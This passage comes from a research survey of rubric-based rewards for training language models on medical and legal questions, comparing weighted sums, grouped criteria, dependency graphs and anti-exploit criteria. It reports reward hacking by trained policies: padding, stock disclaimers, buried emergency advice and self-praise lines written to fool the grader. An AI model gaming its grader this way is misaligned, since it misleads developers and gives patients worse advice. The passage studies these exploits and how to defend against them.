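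Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model a looser medical prompt. They asked for 7 to 20 self-contained, one-sentence criteria but did not rule out compound or overlapping ones. Two of the prompt's four sample criteria overlap, since one penalises an answer for failing to identify option B as correct and another rewards it for stating that the final answer is B.

Shen and colleagues' prompt is closer to PRBench's instructions. They warn that most criteria containing "and" can be split, such as one that requires an answer to state both that George Washington was the first US president and that he served two terms. They also suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria, which keeps the criteria useful for GRPO.

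### Do graders agree more on atomic criteria?

Graders can be very consistent on atomic criteria. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. *SWE Atlas* also reports substantial agreement between different graders and attributes it to atomic, self-contained criteria, but it does not compare them with compound versions.

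*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, compared yes-or-no verdicts with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. Model graders agreed with people more closely on yes-or-no verdicts (macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76) than on the three-level scale (0.53–0.57). Some of this gain comes from having fewer possible verdicts, because random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.5 with two.

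In medicine, RubricsTree agreed with a panel of six experts much more closely than an older grader that applied broad principles (a kappa of 0.787 compared with 0.431). But the size of the criteria wasn't the only difference between the two systems. Experts had refined RubricsTree using 4,000 real user questions, and a separate model selected the relevant criteria for each question.

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, varied how detailed the rubrics were for HealthBench questions. Qwen models compared a physician's answer with a bad one using no rubric, five general headings, 37 criteria shared across many questions, or the physicians' criteria for that question. The models picked the physician's answer most often when they used the question-specific criteria, while coarse criteria produced many ties because both answers met them. But Dhole created the bad answers by asking a model to satisfy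 rubrics from unrelated questions, which probably made them easy to catch with question-specific criteria.

Splitting a rubric does not always bring automated graders' ratings closer to people's. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the same grading task on student essays. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. In one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human ratings of organisation was 0.448 when it graded every criterion in one request and 0.497 when each criterion had its own request. Adding examples and context raised it to 0.544, but the same additions lowered a Llama model's agreement from 0.547 to 0.529. Huynh and colleagues conclude that simpler prompts do not guarantee better agreement.

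In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. Graders can also be too strict. When experts judged that a research plan met a criterion, the graders tested by Goel and colleagues agreed only 22–49% of the time, compared with 89–98% when the experts judged it unmet. Goel and colleagues think the graders and experts differed over partly met criteria. Splitting such criteria would probably raise scores, and the increase would be justified.

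### Training on finer criteria

Shen and colleagues test most directly whether finer, less redundant criteria produce better policies. In their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a model drafts criteria after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of those answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two finer ones. One filter rejects any proposal that an existing criterion covers by 70% or more, and another removes criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejections. On a general benchmark of answer pairs, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

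The last step gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to move together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

Suppose the three criteria about organisation correlate at 0.9 with each other, the other seven are independent, and all ten vary equally. Each organisation criterion then gets a weight of about 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the others. The group's share of the reward falls from 30% to about 20%, still well above the 12.5% that merging them into one would give.

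Shen and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 general chat prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, and then tested the models on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. The overall scores below use the team's own averaging method, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.9 | 37.1 |
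| Ordinary model-written criteria | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Split and filtered, correlation-aware weights | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Splitting and filtering added less than a point for either model, and the new weights added 1.6 or 1.7 more. These gains are small, although the rubrics rank in the same order for both models. Qwen's completeness score was also erratic, falling from 63.3 with ordinary criteria to 54.9 with split ones, then rising to 71.7 with the new weights.

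HealthBench-Hard uses physicians' criteria that the policies had not trained on, so the gains extend beyond the training rubrics. But Shen and colleagues evaluated the policies only with rubrics, so a policy that padded its answers to cover more points could have shown similar gains.

*Health-SCORE*, by contrast, merged physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health-data tasks into 29 shared principles, such as staying faithful to the patient's records. A model selected the relevant principles for each question. Policies trained this way were competitive with policies trained on the physicians' question-specific criteria, even when scored on the physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had less success applying four generic criteria to every question. They also found that keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Covering the important points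 for a question may therefore matter more than dividing them finely.

None of these experiments trained matching policies on compound and atomic versions of the same criteria and then measured over-crediting. The argument that atomic criteria reduce gaming is based mainly on the kinds of error that graders make. Even perfect splitting would leave 64% of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

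### Where splitting and listing fall short

No list can cover every way an answer might be wrong. PRBench asks writers to cover all aspects of a perfect response, which is more manageable, but a rubric that does so still omits most of the errors in an imperfect one. Even policies trained with RubricHub's long medical rubrics gave answers that judges working without a rubric liked less.

Trying to make a rubric exhaustive can make matters worse by adding mostly presence criteria. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the prompt requests a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a 100-word limit and a ban on technical jargon. The refined rubric has 30, and only one concerns brevity. An email could hardly be short if it met all the others, which include requirements for an analogy, a case study, statistics and the technical methods used.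 Two of them give separate credit for mentioning better search rankings.

In their legal example, about whether a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible in a malicious prosecution case, refinement expanded the rubric from six criteria to ten. The new rubric still has a compound criterion that requires all four elements of the claim, and two others that both reward weighing the evidence's value against its potential for prejudice. Automatic refinement therefore needs a lawyer's review, even when the instructions forbid compound and overlapping criteria.

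Some requirements should stay together. The bicarbonate rubric requires about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. Applying the atomic rule strictly would split this into an amount and a period, so an answer that gave the right amount but told the doctor to inject it all at once would earn half the credit for a dangerous instruction. The same problem arises when separate criteria make up one decision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows a trained policy responding to an emergency with 2,165 characters of other material before it first advises calling 911. Requiring related criteria to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the policy's loss on physicians' criteria.

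## How verdicts are combined into a score

A rubric's criteria determine what the grader checks, and a separate rule combines the grader's verdicts into one score. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision by meeting easier criteria. This is how the long answer about the baby with a fever won without advising urgent assessment.

The weighted sum also makes easy criteria the better target for training. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward is

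$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each percentage point added to $p_i$ therefore raises the expected reward by a fixed amount, however hard it is to gain. Suppose the policy recommends urgent assessment in 20% of its answers to this question and adds the line about professionals in 30%. Learning to add the line every time would raise the expected reward by 0.14. Learning to recommend urgent assessment 50% of the time would raise it by only 0.09 and is harder, because the policy has to work out that a fever is dangerous at six weeks old.

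### Alternatives to the weighted sum

One alternative is a holistic score, where the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best variant. The grader can then let a missed emergency outweigh everything else and mark an answer down for faults that no criterion mentions. However, the developer no longer has a record of which criteria the answer met, and the reward depends more on the grader's own biases, which may include a bias toward long answers.

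Another option is to make some criteria essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. Their model, trained to answer questions about images, scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Their method also changed how the criteria were graded, so this rule may not account for all of the gain.

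A joint condition is less drastic, because it makes credit depend only on the other criteria in the same group. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the behaviour it describes. If the rubric has groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$ with minus signs ignored, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

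*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric. Its formula takes a product over each group of criteria, and the product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds.

Suppose the fever rubric has two groups. The first contains urgent assessment and taking the temperature (A and B), and the second contains fluids, causes and the line about professionals (C, D and E). Each group has a weight of 5. The short answer completes the first group and the long answer completes the second, so they tie:

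| Rule | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Joint conditions on {A, B} and {C, D, E} | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| The same groups, with a failure clause on the second | 5/10 | 0/10 |
| One joint condition on all five criteria | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The long answer no longer scores higher, but it can still offset failures in one group of criteria with passes in the other. If these two answers were the whole GRPO group, their rewards would be equal and would provide no learning signal for the policy.

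A failure clause breaks the tie by cancelling a group's credit under a stated condition. Here, the second group could fail if the answer offers home care instead of urgent assessment. The long answer does this, so it drops to zero, while the short answer keeps its 5 points. With an ordinary penalty, an answer could earn the lost points back by adding more material. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, violating a strict criterion similarly gives a whole dimension of the rubric a penalty score, although the other dimensions still count towards the total.

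### What joint conditions reward

Joint conditions change which improvements are worth making. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the value of improving on criterion $i$ in group $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

When a group of criteria earns credit only if all of them are met, each criterion is worth more if the policy is likely to meet the others. Suppose the policy recommends urgent assessment 20% of the time and explains how to take a temperature 90% of the time. Under the weighted sum, the marginal values are 0.3 for assessment and 0.2 for temperature. Under the joint condition, they are 0.45 and 0.1, so training more strongly rewards recommending urgent assessment, which is the more important advice.

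The same formula can also reward padding. If the policy already lists causes and mentions professionals 90% of the time, the marginal value of advice on fluids rises from 0.1 to about 0.41, because that advice would complete the second group. Joint conditions discourage padding more reliably when easy criteria share a group with a hard one.

### How ProRubric writes its groups

ProRubric creates the groups once, before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads a question and its criteria, usually 20 to 30, and sorts the criteria into two to five groups. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves, ending with a failure clause. An automatic check confirms that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the paragraphs are medically correct.

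During training, the grader reads these paragraphs and gives one yes-or-no verdict on each. The product in the formula is therefore an instruction to the grader, and no program enforces it.

One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, which ProRubric divides among recognising the emergency (59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that fails every emergency criterion can still earn 75% of the reward.

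The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, which is the kind of mistake a failure clause should catch. It also fails if the answer sends the patient to hospital without advising them not to eat or drink. This second condition works like a presence criterion with a veto, and a doctor might not think leaving out that advice should fail the whole group.

### The medical results

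*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared these rules in its medical runs by training Qwen3-4B with three seeds per rule. Doubao-mini graded answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the finished policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria that were not used in training. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria specific to each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on the consensus criteria, which practising clinicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

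| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
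| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of those points, while ProRubric recovered 10.8 and had slightly higher coverage. Every ProRubric seed scored higher than every weighted-sum seed, with ProRubric's worst at 34.5 and the weighted sum's best at 28.4.

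In one test case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury the emergency referral in a long answer. ProRubric's policy met both in 5,277 characters.

The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness score was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum, and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. Grouping the original criteria gave about 40.9. Training on the holistic score gave 47.6, slightly better than ProRubric, without any grouping or rewriting.

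DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and judged the results, which could have favoured ProRubric. When another model wrote the groups, appropriateness fell by less than two points for the same seed. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different company, ranked the methods in nearly the same order but put plain grouping (22.4) and the holistic score (21.6) slightly above ProRubric (20.3). All three were well above the weighted sum (14.4) and below the untrained model (33.7). The evidence for replacing the weighted sum is therefore stronger than the evidence for ProRubric's rewriting.

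### Length, weights and slower learning

The trained policies wrote much longer answers, which might have lowered their appropriateness scores. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. With both methods limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging without a rubric, preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the weighted sum's in 83% of the pairs that had a clear winner.

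Changing the weights didn't help either. The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalised needless tests. About 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the weights were originally equal, the critical criteria would have carried roughly 38% of the positive weight after the change, with most of it still on other criteria. A much larger weight might work better, but it would come closer to making the critical criteria essential.

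A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness, mostly by preventing the policy from learning. With a strong penalty, the weighted sum reached 49.3 for appropriateness, but its coverage fell to 28.4, close to the untrained model's 26.6. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. For a developer unwilling to give up much appropriateness, ProRubric with a moderate penalty looks more useful than ProRubric alone.

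Appropriateness also fell early under the weighted sum. In a repeat of the runs, tested on 300 questions, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 training steps and to 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. ProRubric therefore gives a developer who regularly checks held-out scores more time to stop training.

### Testing a reward before training

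A developer can look for bad incentives without training a policy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, not rewritten | Holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
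| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Meet part of a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

The paraphrase should not change the reward, so differences of about a point probably aren't meaningful. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowers it by only 0.9, so a policy that did both would still gain reward. Grouping alone removes the reward for naming an item, while ProRubric also penalises the needless test. The holistic score has no failure clauses but penalises that test almost as much.

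Even ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points when the key advice is removed. One likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group, so they had no credit there to lose. Joint conditions therefore do little to penalize the removal of good advice from a group that the answer already fails.

ProRubric also still rewards relevant material that nobody asked for. On 35 medical questions, adding such material raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. This helps explain why ProRubric's answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

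Developers can run this test on any new rubric with little effort. A legal version could add the name of a statute without applying it, or delete the warning that a deadline has passed, and check whether the score changes as it should. The test only covers edits the developer thinks of, though, and a policy may find others.

### Limits of the ProRubric results

Every rubric-trained 4B policy scored below the untrained model on appropriateness, including ProRubric with the strongest penalty for drift (53.6). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the result a better trade-off because the untrained model meets few of the question-specific criteria. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy was an improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it to the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in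 80%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, did much better on this measure. The examples came from RubricHub, which had sampled six answers to each question and kept the one with the highest rubric score. The fine-tuned 4B model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and had about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric. The 8B version scored 75.6. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes against the rubric far less than hundreds of training steps do, so a flawed rubric may be safe for selecting examples even if it is unsafe as a reward.

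Imitation had costs outside this test. The 4B model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. The 8B model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. (One fine-tuned model covered all four subjects in the study, while each rubric-trained policy specialised in one.)

The results also don't show that credit for a group must be all or nothing. ProRubric with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3, which is within the normal variation between seeds. Putting every criterion into one group gave the same appropriateness but lower coverage. In about two thirds of the GRPO groups in those runs, every answer got the same reward, which provided no training signal.

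The evidence for failure clauses is weaker still. Removing them led to an average loss of 2.3 points (4.0, 2.1 and 0.9 for the three seeds). The true effect could be larger, because the removal deleted only sentences with recognisable failure wording and so was incomplete.

The other subjects behaved differently. For this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the same four general criteria in every subject, including whether the answer addressed the main request first and left out needless material:

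| Subject | Untrained score | Change after weighted sum | Change after ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or using a holistic score removed most of the loss. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a specific derivation, so answers rarely earn credit for just naming an item, but they still earn it for longer derivations that nobody requested. Writing improved even under the weighted sum, for unclear reasons. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the others 27 to 32, so the study can't separate the effect of subject from that of rubric size.

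The study didn't cover law. A question about whether a client can still sue resembles the medical cases, because one decision matters most. A request to survey the case law may be more like ResearchQA, a test that uses research questions and rewards broad answers. ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum on that test (with the 4B model, 61.1 compared with 62.9), partly because its answers left out less common material.

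### Missing criteria or the sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal in their experiments to missing criteria, especially ones about errors and needless material. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the verdicts. These explanations cover different failures. No method of combining verdicts will catch a wrong dose that no criterion mentions. But an answer can also get the higher score without recommending urgent assessment even though the rubric has a criterion for it, and that failure comes from how the verdicts are combined.

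Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments can distinguish grading errors from faults in the reward, but they can't separate the effects of missing criteria from those of the weighted sum, because every run used a weighted sum. The researchers suggest reweighting criteria or adding negative ones as the next test.

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them is the best test of whether summing verdicts causes the loss, because the wording stays the same. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, so summing accounts for part of it. The test doesn't fully isolate summing, though, because the grader now gives one verdict per group and may also judge more strictly. The holistic score is harder to interpret because the grader can also apply standards that aren't in the rubric. ProRubric rewrites the criteria and adds failure clauses, so its gain can't be attributed to the change in scoring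 alone.

Another control in the ProRubric study tests missing criteria more directly. It adds one criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person who asked. The appropriateness scores were:

| Criteria | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion while keeping the sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria. Doing both recovered more than either alone, which suggests that each explanation is partly right. ProRubric with the added criterion was still 11 points below the untrained model.

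The added criterion had an advantage because it requires nearly the same thing as the clinicians' criteria used in the test. It also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the number of groups. It mostly detects length. The training grader failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 82%, but removing the most important sentence raised it to only 57%.

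### Credit that depends on a prerequisite

Joint conditions treat every criterion in a group alike, although one often depends on another. Analysing the evidence is worth little if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caution makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a weighted sum gives credit or applies a penalty when the condition it depends on doesn't hold. This can happen even if every verdict is correct.

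Their method, called GEAR, has a model draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric. It then reduces a criterion's credit according to how likely its prerequisites are to hold:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the grader's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria it depends on. $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that is kept if prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ doesn't apply without $j$. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

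Suppose urgent assessment is a strong prerequisite for the advice on fluids, the causes and the line about professionals. The long answer keeps its 2 points for taking the temperature but only 20% of the other 5 points, so it scores 3/10, while the short answer still scores 5/10. If urgent assessment were only a weak prerequisite, the two answers would tie at 5/10.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule, using three seeds, and tested them on 500 HealthBench questions and on PLawBench, a benchmark of legal case analysis:

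| Reward rule | HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B | PLawBench, Qwen2.5-7B | PLawBench, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 54.1 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 54.6 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 62.5 | 75.2 | 76.9 |

The gains remained when the team switched to each benchmark's own grading method. Averaged over the two models, the PLawBench score rose from 68.1 to 74.4 with Gemini as the grader. This is rare evidence that the way verdicts are combined matters for legal answers. However, all the scores are rubric scores, and the comparison omits the untrained models, so it can't show whether training made the answers worse overall. People preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of pairs, excluding ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

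Withholding all credit after a failed prerequisite did worse than the weighted sum, which seems to conflict with ProRubric's success. Grading errors may explain the difference. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria an answer meets and judges five criteria separately, a perfect answer passes all five only 59% of the time. ProRubric's grader gives one verdict on the whole group, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. On 300 cases labelled by people, the strict rule kept only 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

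A developer can get some of GEAR's benefit by rewording the criteria and keeping the weighted sum. When Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the criteria that depended on it, the average score across their three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The rewording makes the criteria compound again, which gives up some of the protection that atomic criteria offer against lenient graders.

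The graph can also be wrong. Two people checked 180 of its dependencies and found 91.7% valid, but they didn't look for missing ones. A graph with the same number of randomly placed dependencies scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below the plain weighted sum. A clinician or lawyer would therefore need to review the graph along with the criteria.

### When equal weights have unequal effects

Even without dependencies, a criterion's weight doesn't fully determine its influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the grader's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by this gain.

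Suppose a lenient grader gives credit for urgent assessment to 95% of the answers that recommend it and to 50% of those that only mention a doctor. Recommending urgent assessment instead of only mentioning a doctor then adds an average of 1.35 points to the score (0.45 × 3 points). The line about professionals is easier to recognise. If the grader credits 99% of the answers that include it and 4% of those that don't, including it adds an average of 1.9 points (0.95 × 2 points). The routine line therefore raises the score more than the urgent recommendation does, although the rubric gives it less weight.

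Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to give every criterion the same gain, with Mistral-7B as the grader, and the rankings got worse. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A criterion with a small gain often has noisy scores, and stretching those scores also stretches the noise.

They instead limit how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two answers. This produced their best rankings, and their best score on a writing benchmark when they used it as a training reward. However, they count an answer as better if it meets more criteria, with every criterion counting equally. Their method makes the sum more accurate, but it would still rank the long answer about the baby higher, because that answer meets four criteria and the short one meets two.

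*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* sorts HealthBench's criteria into five classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and trains on one class at a time instead of combining them all at once. During the accuracy stage, a policy therefore can't make up for inaccurate answers by making them more complete. Policies with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher with this method than with a weighted sum.

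According to the paper, the gain occurs because averaging the classes shrinks the differences between answers' rewards. The variance of the rewards was 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinkage, so the smaller variance can't explain the gain by itself. The order of the classes also affected the results, so a developer who uses this method has to choose an order as well as a set of weights.

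## Items written against known exploits

A scoring rule uses only the verdicts on a rubric's criteria, so it can't penalize a trick that no criterion covers. Once a developer has seen the trick, the obvious remedy is to add a criterion that fails answers that use it.

### From a bad answer to a new criterion

The developer first collects bad answers that scored well. One way is to sort a checkpoint's answers by training score and have an expert, or a judge without the rubric, read the ones at the top. The developer then works out what earned the undeserved points. *CARE* (2026), a method for updating rubrics, distinguishes a flawed criterion, which needs rewriting, from a gap in coverage, which needs a new constraint. If the long answer about the baby with a fever got credit for urgent assessment just by mentioning a doctor, the developer should reword criterion A. If it scored well by adding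 a lot of general advice, the rubric needs a new criterion.

Before training resumes, the developer should check that the new criterion fails the answers that prompted it and passes honest ones, especially those that resemble the exploit. After retraining, the developer reads the top-scoring answers again, because the policy may have found another exploit.

These invented criteria target five common tricks, using the earlier questions about the baby and the expired contract claim:

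| Trick | Criterion | Honest answer that should still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Leaves out general information that would not affect what this parent does next | A longer answer to a parent who also asked about causes |
| Boilerplate warnings | Any advice to see a professional says how soon and why | An answer about a trivial problem that gives no such advice |
| Self-praise | Makes no claim to be accurate, complete or compliant | An answer that admits it doesn't know which state's law applies |
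| Buried decision | Tells the parent to get urgent assessment within the first two sentences | An answer that opens with one sentence of sympathy |
| Hedging without an answer | Says whether the claim is too late, or names the missing fact that would settle it | "That depends on the date of the breach", to a client who never gave it |

A new criterion may also conflict with an old one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that 8.4% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics went to criteria for safety statements, which a stock disclaimer can satisfy. A developer who adds the criterion about boilerplate also needs to rewrite these old criteria, because otherwise the rubric will both reward and penalise the disclaimer.

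### Self-praise and the weight of a penalty

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that added criteria of this kind after seeing a policy cheat. The team was training Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the policy began adding lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the grader into giving high rewards.

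The team responded by training the grader on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with those verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1). They also added two criteria to every rubric. One required an answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluation, and the other required a complete answer whose last sentence was not cut off.

He and colleagues say the added criteria solved the problem. When they removed the criteria, the policy again tended to produce artifacts or overlong answers that fooled the grader. They give an example but no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The policy's score on their own benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but that gain comes from the whole training method. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) also used a defence rubric based on exploits observed in training. Both projects trained on general tasks, outside medicine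 and law.

AdvancedIF's reward made the two criteria unusually powerful. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing either new criterion cost it everything. In a weighted sum, a policy can accept the penalty and keep the trick. Suppose a trick earns $g$ extra points, the grader catches it with probability $d$, and the grader wrongly fails honest answers on the new criterion with probability $f$. A criterion of weight $w$ makes the trick unprofitable only if

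$$w(d-f) > g$$

The long answer about the baby leads the short one by 2 points. If the grader fails 70% of padded answers ($d$) and 10% of honest ones ($f$), the anti-padding criterion needs a weight above 3.3, which is more than the rubric gives to urgent assessment. Self-praise may need a larger penalty, because one sentence of it can change the grader's verdicts on several criteria. If the grader can't distinguish the trick from honest writing, $d$ and $f$ are equal and no weight is enough.

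A veto avoids this arithmetic. Yu and colleagues treat repetitive text and inconsistent language as critical violations when they combine scores. ProRubric's failure clauses apply the same idea to groups of criteria, although removing them lowered results by only 2.3 points on average. But like any all-or-nothing rule, a veto makes grading errors more harmful.

He and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing reward produced a better policy than rewarding the share of criteria met (58.1 compared with 53.6). Their benchmark also counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours the stricter reward. They report 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores behind that figure average only 52.8, so it is unclear whether partial strictness helps.

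The closest medical evidence comes from the ProRubric study, where adding a criterion about staying in scope recovered part of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. The general negative criteria that Li and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues tried brought no gain. In both studies, a model wrote these criteria in advance by predicting what would need to be penalised. A criterion based on the policy's actual answers is more likely to penalise something the policy does.

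### Correcting for length

Length is the best-documented exploit in medical rubric training. Answers nearly tripled in length under Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader and nearly quadrupled under the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

OpenAI now corrects for length when it reports scores on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark for clinicians' tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that extra text may be useful but also gives an answer more chances to meet positive criteria. The company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rose with length. If $S$ is the original score out of 100 and $L$ is the average length in characters, the adjusted score is

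$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - k\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

The rate $k$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. The rate for Consensus may be low partly because the OpenAI models in the card all score about 95 there, which leaves little room for improvement.

On the main HealthBench, the correction changes the ranking:

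| Model | Average length | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
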